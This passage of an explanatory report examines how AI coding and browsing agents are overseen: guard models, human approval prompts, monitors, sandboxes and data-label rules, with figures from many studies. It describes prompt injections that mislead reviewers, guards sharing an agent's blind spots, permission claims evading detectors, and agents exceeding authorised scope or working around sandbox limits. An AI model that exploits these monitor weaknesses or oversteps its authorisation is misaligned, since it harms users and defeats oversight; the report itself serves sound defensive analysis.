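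OpenAI's product had a miss rate of 9.7% for overeager actions, compared with 17% for Anthropic's. These rates don't show which product is better, because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's came from real sessions.

The products also give their guards different evidence. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer usually receives the user's messages and the results of the agent's earlier actions, and it can look things up. It can therefore check facts that auto mode's guard lacks, but some of what it reads may come from an attacker.

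OpenAI reports that attackers misled Auto-review into approving some commands during the company's own tests, and it does not expect such a system ever to provide firm guarantees. Auto-review also never examines what Codex does inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues add that it should not count as protection against a model that deliberately hides its aims, since such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox.

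### Comparing the guard with 1,053 people

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human review. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

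The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, but tiredness during the session explains only a small part of the misses. If every tester had stayed as alert as at the start, they would have refused about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, which is still fewer than one in five. Some testers may already have had a habit of clicking through such prompts. Part of the fall may also reflect differences between people, if the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who worked fastest and read least.

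Anthropic does not report how many harmless prompts the testers refused or how many harmless commands the guard blocked in the same sessions. A full comparison needs these false alarms, because a reviewer who refused everything would have caught every dangerous command. The launch figures suggest that auto mode causes few false alarms, and ordinary users reject only 3% of prompts, so they can't raise many either. A small difference in strictness can't explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

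### What a person adds behind the guard

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused six that auto mode allowed. Auto mode blocked 937 commands in all, so both it and the testers caught the other 137. Neither caught the remaining 110.

| | Guard blocked | Guard allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
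| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The guard missed 116 commands, and people caught six of these, about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands the guard caught. If human and machine failures had been independent, people would have caught about 16 of the guard's misses. The commands the guard missed were therefore also harder for people to spot, just as phishing emails that get past a filter tend to be better made. Changes in attention can't explain the difference, because the testers decided without help from the guard.

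Six misses are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if each miss were a separate test, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The uncertainty is greater if a few commands account for most of the misses, and Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used.

In this experiment, the guard cuts the number of dangerous commands that go ahead from 910 with people alone to 116 with the guard alone. When a person also checks whatever the guard allows, the number is 110. But people miss a larger share of the dangerous commands that reach them when the guard is in place, 95% compared with 86% without it.

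To catch those six, a person would still have to answer nearly all the prompts, because the guard approves nearly everything. She would be as tired as before, and dangerous commands would be about nine times rarer among those she saw. She might also trust the guard and look less carefully, as people often do with automation that usually works. For someone clicking through a long series of prompts that a guard has already approved, even 5% may be too optimistic.

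People may still catch some of what a guard misses. The testers were working outside their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose, so the study excluded the kind of knowledge that could make a person's review most useful. For example, a programmer may know that a certain folder holds the only copy of a customer's data, which neither a hired tester nor a guard model could know. The study also didn't test people who receive a few well-explained requests a day instead of a stream of routine ones.

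A firm could also ask people to review only what the guard blocks. They could correct false alarms but would never see the actions it wrongly approved. Codex offers something similar, letting a user approve a denied action for one retry, which Auto-review then judges again. If people treated denied actions as the testers treated ordinary prompts, they would approve 800 of the 937 that the guard had rightly blocked. They would probably be more careful, because the denial is a warning.

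### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions that used manual approval with sessions that used auto mode. All were from May and June 2026, came from users who had opted in to data analysis, and had been flagged for review by Anthropic's safety pipeline. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

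These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flags. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of them involving serious harm, and the pipeline flags all 63. If it flags 1,000 sessions in total in manual mode and 2,625 in auto mode, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though serious harm is equally common in both. Auto mode could get more flags in this way if the guard's own blocks tend to trigger them. If the pipeline flagged fewer harmless sessions in auto mode, the comparison would understate auto mode's advantage. Anthropic does not publish the numbers needed to tell which is the case.

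The comparison also leaves out any harmful session that the pipeline never flagged, which could favour auto mode. The harm that remains in auto mode sessions comes from actions that the guard allowed or never reviewed. If the pipeline relies on similar models, it may miss some of the same actions, and the 2.4% would not include them. Manual sessions have no guard to block the harm that models easily detect, so the pipeline would probably find a larger share of the harm in those sessions.

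Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. Grading a random sample of all sessions in the same way would resolve the doubts about flagging, but Anthropic would have to assign modes at random to account for differences between users.

### Tests from outside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI each tested its own product, decided what counted as dangerous and chose which results to publish. Anthropic also brought in two outside organisations. One of them, the AI safety company Apollo Research, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and shared the successful ones, which Anthropic used to improve the guard. Across those attacks and a second set that Anthropic never saw, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen set, the improved guard caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed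 about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. This is good evidence that the guard had not just learned to recognise particular examples.

The other organisation, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The result is weaker evidence for auto mode than it seems, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average with permission checks switched off, so the guard had almost nothing to stop.

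When GPT-5.6 Sol ran with full access and no reviewer, 19.03% of attacks succeeded. Auto-review and its sandbox together stopped about seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. In OpenAI's own test, Auto-review denied 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection. The two tests used different attacks and setups, and OpenAI has since released a newer version, but a buyer who had seen only the 99.3% figure would have expected a better result.

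Simon Willison, who had declined to trust AI assistants with irreversible actions, wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem for Claude Code's users, but he also asked for "more independent confirmation" (Willison, 2026).

Ji, Li and colleagues had already tested auto mode independently in April, with much worse results (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026). They wrote 128 requests with a clear purpose but unclear scope, such as asking the agent to cancel "my stale job" when several similar jobs existed. They used fixed rules to define which items the user had authorised. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected items outside the authorised set. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81%.

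In 51 of those cases, the agent had edited a file in the project folder, which auto mode allows without consulting the guard. Often the agent could not find the usual command, so it edited the list of jobs or stored files directly. It was not trying to evade the guard. The guard reviewed the other 91 unauthorised actions and allowed 64 (70%). It also blocked 22 of the 69 authorised actions it reviewed (32%). The guard was bad at telling authorised actions from unauthorised ones, so a stricter threshold would not have solved the problem.

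Anthropic's launch post gives "clean up old branches" and "cancel my job" as examples of vague requests where auto mode should block a hasty action. In the stress test, auto mode allowed 17 of 22 unauthorised actions on branches (separate working versions of the code) and 17 of 32 on jobs. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with permission checks switched off.

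Ji and colleagues point out that their 81% is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised items side by side, and their simulated systems kept important records in the project folder, where the agent could edit them. On many real systems, those records are on a server that the agent can reach only with a command, which the guard would review. The test also used only one agent model, and Anthropic has changed the guard since. The 70% is more informative than the 81% because it shows how often the guard itself can fail when the danger depends on exactly what the user meant.

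### What the text does not reveal

Guards have a similar weakness against attackers. Many products use detectors, small models that scan incoming text for signs of prompt injection. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (May 2026), Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two of Meta's detectors on 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed only in one clause, which was a claim that the assistant already had permission to act in one version and a neutral request in the other. Neither version contained an obvious injection phrase such as "ignore all instructions".

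The researchers scored the detectors by how often they rated a randomly chosen email with the false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen neutral one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the two detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59. Both do a different job from auto mode's guard. Meta built them to recognise the wording of injections, and they read only the email, not the user's instructions, so no reader in their position could tell whether the claim of permission was true.

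Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian turn this into a more general argument. Two situations can look identical to a guard even though the user's manager really approved a payment in one and an attacker invented the approval in the other. The guard has the same information both times, so it must allow the payment with the same probability, p. It then lets through a share p of the attacks and blocks a share 1 − p of the genuine requests. These two error rates add up to 100%, however capable the guard is.

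Only better evidence, such as an answer from the manager, can solve this problem. The argument explains why a guard can recognise a danger and still misjudge whether someone consented to it, as auto mode's guard did. It does not prove that such indistinguishable pairs always exist, and a firm that checks more claims will have fewer of them.

A command's wording also may not show what it will do. The common programming command "make clean" runs instructions stored in a project file, which could delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which a tool the user asked the agent to run also destroyed a file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. With auto mode, harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. The researchers had replaced Anthropic's guard model with one from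 OpenAI, so this result reflects auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic's customers use.

Wu and colleagues then tried giving a guard more evidence. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, gives the guard a summary of what changed, and undoes the changes if the guard objects. With the summary, the guard allowed harm in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, down from 17.6% without it, and blocked 1.0% of the matching harmless tasks, down from 61.8%. The researchers were testing their own system, and no attacker was trying to deceive it.

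### When the guard and the agent are similar models

When auto mode launched, its guard was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same family as the agents it supervised. Auto-review likewise uses an OpenAI model to check an OpenAI agent. Models this similar may fail on the same cases, as the assistant and the guard did at the clerk's firm.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, describes this problem with a formula from earlier research on software reliability. Let b be the chance that the agent attempts something dangerous in a given situation, and t the chance that the guard would miss it. Both vary from one situation to another. If chance alone decides the rest, then

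share of situations with a missed dangerous action = average b × average t + covariance of b and t.

The covariance is positive when situations that are hard for the agent also tend to be hard for the guard. Suppose half of all situations are easy and half are hard. The agent goes wrong in 1% of the easy ones and 9% of the hard ones, an average of 5%. The guard misses 1% of dangerous actions in easy situations and 19% in hard ones, an average of 10%. The guard therefore misses a dangerous action in 0.86% of all situations, more than the 0.5% you get by multiplying the averages, because both models do worse in the hard half.

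Ghanem proposes measuring the problem by comparing how often the guard misses the agent's own mistakes with how often it misses mistakes that researchers plant independently. If it misses the agent's own mistakes more often, it shares some of the agent's blind spots. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published this comparison. The 89% in the tester study comes from planted commands, so it may overstate how well the guard catches Claude's own mistakes. Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from an agent's own mistakes, but it was measured on a different set of actions and an earlier version of the guard, so comparing the two results would mean little.

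A guard model from another company would probably help, but less than one might hope. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested models on assigning tasks to teammates and found that some cases were hard for every model, which alone made joint errors roughly 4 to 11 times as common as they would be if errors were independent. More accurate models also shared further errors with copies of themselves, and using a mixture of models removed only this extra overlap.

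A model can also be too lenient with its own work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to judge the same action both as something they had just done in the conversation and as material a user presented in a new one. The models often rated the action as safer when it appeared to be their own. In one test this made them five times as likely to approve code written after a prompt injection. Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect.

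Auto mode and Auto-review both ask for the guard's decision separately from the agent's own conversation, which should avoid most of this bias. But separation doesn't help when both models lack the same knowledge or rely on the same false document. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that guards checking payments failed together when they read the same falsified evidence, even if they ran on different models. A second guard that read the same fraudulent email would therefore do little to protect the clerk's firm, but the firm could compare the new account number with the supplier's existing record, which doesn't depend on the email.

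## What an approval prompt must show a person

People approve dangerous actions partly because they are tired of prompts, but someone alert and careful can make the same mistake if the prompt omits the fact that would have made them refuse. Most prompts show one action, such as a command to run or a message to send. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle their users' files, found that prompts showing a command instead of its effect contributed to 31 of the 290 reports it analysed.

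Describing the next action's effect does not always help, because the harm may depend on something the agent did several steps earlier.

### A permitted email with a forbidden attachment

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that could come from the clerk's firm. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent reads a vendor's note that contains an attacker's instructions, and it copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

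The user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, so she could read the whole prompt and still approve it. She would have no reason to refuse unless she knew that the attachment contains the rows she had said must not leave. The agent put them there before the prompt appeared. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, unlike a local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, which is visible in the request.

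A complete log would show that the agent copied the rows, but the user would have to find that entry and connect it with the email. The researchers therefore designed an approval screen that makes the connection for her. It shows her original restriction word for word, along with the exact file and recipient. A sentence just above the buttons states that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. She can open the log entries that support this sentence. The screen does not label the email a violation, so she still has to compare it with her restriction.

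### Four versions of the prompt

To test the design, the researchers recruited 80 volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Every participant judged 12 requests, six legitimate and six unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the interface showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
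| Exact details of the action | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the short description, while legitimate approvals were only about four points lower. Stating the consequence, which added no facts, was associated with a further drop of 8.3 points in unsafe approvals and slightly faster decisions, but the drop could be due to chance. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the estimated drop was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more.

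Stating the consequence also didn't help in the hardest cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the statement. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

The participants were unpaid and had nothing of their own at stake, which may have made them careless. But half of their requests were unsafe, so they had far more reason for suspicion than an office worker does. If only one request in 1,000 were unsafe and people approved and refused at the same rates, then out of 10,000 requests, people with the short description would approve five or six of the ten unsafe ones and refuse about 830 legitimate ones. With the consequence stated, they would approve two or three unsafe requests and refuse about 1,400 legitimate ones. At the median times, they would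 also take 47 hours longer to answer the prompts. In practice, the prevalence effect would probably lead people to refuse fewer requests, including unsafe ones.

### A monitor that can answer "unknown"

In this design, the statement on the screen comes from a monitor that records what the agent does and, like the guard in auto mode, never reads the agent's explanations. The monitor also tracks where data came from. When the agent writes a new file, that file inherits the recorded origins of everything the agent read to write it.

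Tracing a file back to its source data isn't enough to decide the invoice case, because a permitted file of totals also comes from the raw rows. The monitor must also check what the agent did with the rows against the user's restriction. Without this check, the monitor found 30 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69 and raised three times as many false alerts.

The monitor labels each action allowed, violation or unknown, using "unknown" when its record of the relevant data is incomplete. In a test on 120 violations and 120 matching harmless actions, it caught 107 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. Among the harmless actions, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" for two. A monitor with only two verdicts would have had to label those eight unknown cases safe or unsafe. Labeling them safe would have raised misses from seven to 13, and nothing would have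 distinguished the extra six from actions the monitor had correctly allowed.

Hossain and colleagues also let the monitor block actions without asking a person, including actions it classed as unknown. With blocking, two small open models carried out 13 unsafe actions in 240 attacked runs, compared with 110 without it. They also completed 206 of 240 harmless tasks instead of 214. Blocking unknown actions disrupts more harmless work when records have gaps, as they often do in real systems, so the researchers suggest sending those cases to a person and telling her which evidence is missing. In the test of 240 actions, she would have answered eight prompts, six of them about real violations. This would use her attention much better than 240 prompts, but she would never hear about the seven violations the monitor missed.

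These results come from 24 attack templates, most of them run many times, and nearly complete records. When the researchers removed part of the record, the monitor found 51 of the 80 cumulative violations. The volunteers in the approval study saw only accurate statements. A confident but wrong statement of the consequence could mislead a user more than a bare prompt would, and the researchers say this should be tested next.

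### Displays that make people more confident

An earlier study, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), gives some reason to worry about wrong summaries. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged eight answers that a web-browsing agent had already produced, half of them wrong. For four answers, participants saw the usual display of steps and screenshots. For the other four, the display also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. A requirement got a green tick if the agent's record listed it as met, even when the record was wrong.

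With the new display, participants who found an error took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Overall accuracy hardly changed, rising from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers.

They did become surer of the wrong answers they accepted, with average confidence rising from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale. The size of the rise is very uncertain because there were 11 cases on each side. If this result holds, the display left as many errors unnoticed as before and made people less likely to return to them, since a person who feels sure has less reason to look again.

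The same researchers earlier compared three ways of summarising an agent's work. People identified 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so difficulty may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little except the process.

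A list of the agent's assumptions can reveal problems that don't show up in a list of its steps. In one task, the agent had to work out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. In six runs it couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of the users noticed. The steps in such a run look sensible, but a user who saw "child's price estimated" would know exactly what to check. Participants asked for displays that showed what the agent had failed to find, which is the same kind of information as the monitor's "unknown".

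### Supervising an agent on a manipulative page

In these studies, the agent had already gathered the evidence. A person watching an agent work can, at least in principle, also look at the page herself. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this helps against dark patterns, which are page designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. Examples include a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data and a form that falsely implies registration is required.

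Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone on imitation websites and supervised eight more by watching recordings of Operator, an OpenAI browsing agent. They approved the agent's actions by letting the recording play and could refuse by skipping the task. Each of the 16 tasks contained a different dark pattern.

Averaged across the patterns, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time alone and 85% of the time when supervising. They did better when supervising on ten patterns, the same on four and worse on two. Tang and colleagues describe an improvement in 14 of 16, but that count includes the four ties. The share who avoided the ticked box rose from 33.3% to 80.0%. The share who avoided the false registration requirement fell from 40.0% to 25.0%, but only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one or two people could account for the fall.

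Much of the protection came from the agent. In a separate test without supervisors, Operator avoided 11 of the manipulations by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five best show what human approval adds. People avoided them 54% of the time on average when supervising Operator and 33% when working alone, so supervisors still accepted nearly half. The 54% may overstate how well supervisors recognised manipulation, because someone who skipped a task out of any unease about the agent could avoid the manipulation without recognising it.

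Participants avoided more manipulations when they supervised an agent than when they worked alone, but they noticed fewer. They reported no manipulation after 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent chose, and one said they "did not even see other ones". This can happen if the agent does most of the avoiding.

Supervision also took effort. In interviews, eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the moving page, and sometimes missing actions as they did so. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. The study did not measure workload, so it can't show how much harder supervising was than doing the task.

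### When to ask

If reading a prompt properly takes half a minute, an agent can't ask about every step. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treat the timing of checks as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people use agents. People typically checked the result, and if it was wrong they went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited for it to redo everything from there. Frequent checks take time, but checking late leaves more steps to search and redo.

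Suppose the user has confirmed that everything up to step i is right, and the next check comes after step j. Let c be the time a check takes, and V(j) the expected time still to come after step j if the remaining checks are well placed. Then

expected time = c + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [time to find, correct and redo + V(m − 1)],

where the sum runs over every step m between i + 1 and j. The best place for the next check is the j that makes this total smallest. A program can find it by working backwards from the end of the task, where V is zero.

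In an invented example, an agent does a four-step task. A check takes 10 seconds, reviewing the log takes 5 seconds per step, and redoing a step takes 20 seconds. The table leaves out the agent's first run and the time spent explaining corrections, since neither depends on the schedule.

| When the user checks | Agent gets 80% of steps right | Agent gets 99% of steps right |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 75 s | 41 s |
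| After steps 2 and 4 | 67 s | 22 s |
| After step 4 only | 80 s | 13 s |

One check halfway through saves time with the less reliable agent but wastes it with the better one, whose work the user should check only at the end.

The researchers then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Checks placed by the model cut the average time per task from 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of participants preferred them to a single check at the end. The checks saved about 29% of the time when the agent's error came early, but made the task slightly longer when it came late.

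The model is useful for ordinary mistakes, but two of its assumptions fail for security. One is that a user who checks a result always recognises an error, which people in the other studies often failed to do. The other is that harm can be measured as time spent redoing work, but redoing work cannot recover invoice rows already emailed to an outsider. An attacker also makes the error rate misleading, because an agent may get 99% of steps right in normal use and fail on the one page written to deceive it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions of the model include a compulsory check before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's record. In the invoice task, that check belongs just before the agent sends the email.

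### Can better prompts restore human judgment?

Researchers disagree about how much improving prompts can achieve. One view is that people make poor decisions because prompts give them poor information. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Participants' decisions depended on an action's risk and scope and on whether it fitted the task. The paper recommends prompts that make clear whether an action can be undone and that distinguish what the agent is technically allowed to do from what the user meant. It also recommends letting users reject a whole approach instead of refusing its steps one by one, and warns designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference.

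Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing an agent takes attention, knowledge of the task and a sense of what the agent is doing, and that these abilities fade as people delegate more. The paper extends Bainbridge's point about plant operators to people who use agents. Developers may then train the next system on users' approvals. If users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will favour agents that write summaries like that, whether or not their work is right.

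They consider better tools necessary but insufficient. An explanation helps only a person who still has the attention and skill to question it, and it can sway her before she has formed her own judgment. No screen design can make up for hours of continuous reviewing or for a reviewer who doesn't understand the work.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) offers some support for this pessimism. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including any money, data or recipient involved. People who had to decide on every action still approved those seven 40% of the time. Another group first wrote their own rules for spending, sending,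 deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

Approving an extra action isn't always a mistake. Nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call lowers the first group's approval rate from 40% to 32%. The remaining approvals included letting the agent read private messages and permanently delete an old timesheet, which are harder to explain as helpful extras. The comparison with the rule-writers is less reliable, because Yan recruited some of them later, without random assignment, and they saw a different selection of prompts.

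The approval study by Hossain and colleagues helps separate the two explanations. Unsafe approvals fell sharply when people had a full log, so many of them probably happened because people lacked facts that better prompts can supply. But people still approved 29 unsafe requests when an accurate statement of the consequence appeared next to the restriction it broke. More information would probably not have prevented most of those approvals, which look more like the failures of attention and judgment that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

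The paper's claim about long-term decline remains open. It reports no new experiment, and some of its evidence comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. The studies of prompts were too short to settle the question, since Yan's sessions took about 11 minutes and those in the approval study about 20. A firm could test the claim by using the same prompts for several months, planting harmless violations at a realistic rate, and checking whether its staff catch fewer of them over time.

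Some of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose don't depend on the outcome. A reviewer could record her own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or review a finished batch of related actions at once. An employer could rotate reviewers and make sure that the person who approves an action doesn't gain from it. They also suggest monitoring reviewers for signs of inattention, which is harder to do fairly, because software that treated a pause in typing as inattention would flag people who were reading carefully. In the coding experiment described earlier, Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of their time without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it.

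*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 proposed permission systems, found that commercial agents tend to offer AI review as the only alternative to constant approval requests, and that users can't always control that review. Given that choice, the clerk's firm would do best to let software handle routine steps and ask the clerk only about the few decisions where she has information it lacks, such as whether she agreed to send the auditor those rows. Even with the best screen, about a quarter of unsafe requests got past people, so the firm should not rely on her approval alone to keep its invoices from leaving.

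## Fixed limits that stop an action without judging it

The clerk's firm could also keep its invoices in-house by giving the agent no way to email files to outsiders. A fixed rule like this blocks a whole class of actions, including harmless ones, without assessing each one. A guard model, by contrast, estimates how dangerous each action is and allows those that seem safe enough.

When a fixed rule blocks an attack, software can record the refusal and show it to someone, but an attack that a guard model underestimates goes ahead and looks like any other approved action. Repeated attempts also help an attacker much more against a guard model, because each one is another chance to get past it. If the agent has no way to email outsiders, every attempt to make it do so will fail.

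Fixed rules also appear to stop more attacks than a model's judgment does when attackers adapt to the defence, although there is less evidence for the rules. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites attack success rates above 90% against defences that rely on a model's judgment. In its own preliminary test of one rule-based defence, attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time before the attacker adapted and 2.6% afterwards. Defences that rely on judgment do not always let an agent complete more harmless tasks than rules do. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter that looks for injections cut the share of harmless tasks an agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%, and 8.2% of adapted attacks still succeeded.

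Rules can also fail silently, because a harmful action that they do not forbid goes ahead without a refusal. But a firm can work out much of what a rule allows by reading it, whereas it can find out what a guard model misses only by testing the model.

### Sandboxes

The sandbox around a coding agent is a fixed limit that the computer's operating system enforces. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured the drawbacks of a strict sandbox by giving 12 models 89 programming tasks, first with no restrictions and then with tight ones. Under the tight restrictions, the agent had no administrator rights, could write to only a few folders, and could reach only about 200 approved web domains. Nobody told the agent about these limits, and a forbidden request simply produced an error.

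The strictest policy made seven tasks impossible and lowered the success rate on the other 82 from 72.5% to 65.1%. Over all 89 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most (18.3 percentage points) and Grok 4.5's the least (7.1), but Grok's running costs rose by 167%. Most of the decline came from tasks whose standard solution broke a rule, so a firm could estimate the effect on its own work by checking which routine jobs need something it plans to forbid.

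About a third of the restricted runs hit at least one limit, and those that hit the network limit did so 10.5 times on average. Since the test had no attacker, all of these refusals were false alarms from a security point of view. If a firm had 10,000 such runs a year and an attack caused a refusal in ten of them, it would record refusals in about 3,300 runs, and someone would still have to find the ten that involved an attack.

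The programmer may not learn of a refusal. Agents in the test rarely gave up early and usually looked for another route within the limits, such as building a missing tool from its source code. The user would see only a slower and more expensive job. OpenAI (2026) says that when it runs its coding agent Codex internally, it logs which network requests the sandbox allows and denies. When a security alert comes in, an AI system examines these logs and passes its analysis to the security team.

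A sandbox doesn't block harmful actions that fall within its limits. The sandbox that Davidovich and colleagues built let agents read files everywhere, so it protected files from tampering but not from disclosure. An agent could still copy a customer list to an approved website that accepts uploads.

### Separation inside the browser

Browsers back up the same-origin policy by running websites in separate processes with separate memory, so a malicious page shouldn't be able to read another site's data even if it takes over its own process. When the browser blocks a request between sites, the page's code gets an error. The user usually sees nothing, but this does no harm because the theft has failed.

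A browsing agent has to cross this boundary to do its job, so many products run it in a protected process that exchanges messages with the pages. Lee, Keum and colleagues (2026), in *Site Isolation is Dead*, examined two open-source browsers and seven browser extensions. In all nine, an attacker who had taken over a page's process could exploit these messages to give the agent instructions or steal its data. The attacker first needs a serious browser bug, but researchers find such bugs regularly. The agent treats the forged instruction as the user's own, so no refusal is recorded.

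### Narrow permissions

A permission can apply to one kind of action on one item. In *AC4A* (2026), a user lets an agent look at flights but not book them. When the agent tries to book, the system refuses until she grants permission for that flight, and the agent needs separate permission to read her card details. The system also masks the parts of the page that her permissions don't include. This makes refusals unusually visible to the user, but she gets no signal when the agent misuses a permission she has already granted.

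Ordinary agent software often sets less precise limits. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) cites an audit which found that common frameworks control which tools an agent has but do not recheck the values it enters, so an agent permitted to make payments can pay anyone. In the paper's own experiment, text on a web page led browsing agents to approve access their task didn't require. Without a defence, the agent completed the approval in every attack run of the main test. A permission is a fixed limit only if the agent can't grant it to itself, so the user should grant it somewhere the agent can't click.

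### Tracking where data came from

Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, attach a label to each piece of data and base their rules on the labels. Suppose the clerk asks her agent to pay a supplier $380, using the invoice number on the supplier's website as the reference. An attacker has added a new bank account to the page.

1. The software labels the clerk's request and the firm's own list of supplier accounts as trusted. It labels everything on the web page as untrusted.
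2. It hides the page's text from the model that plans the work and gives that model only a placeholder name for the text.
3. The planner asks a second model, which has no tools, to extract the invoice number and the account number. Both inherit the untrusted label, as does anything else derived from the page.
4. The planner proposes a payment, and the software compares each part's label with the rule for payments.

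| Part of the payment | Source | Label | Label required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to pay | Clerk's request | Trusted | Trusted |
| Amount | Clerk's request | Trusted | Trusted |
| Recipient's account | Web page | Untrusted | Trusted |
| Reference | Web page | Untrusted | Either |

The recipient's account fails the check, so the software refuses the payment however convincing the page was. It would also refuse if the supplier really had changed banks. If the planner takes the account from the firm's list instead, the payment goes to the right supplier, though the attacker could still have altered the reference without anyone noticing. The list needs a similar rule, because an attacker who had changed the supplier's entry would have an account with a trusted label.

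In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe a rule of this kind for messages in FIDES. The recipient must come from trusted data, but the text does not have to. They tested a looser rule for payments, which checked the label on the decision to pay but not on the account number, so it would have allowed the payment in the example.

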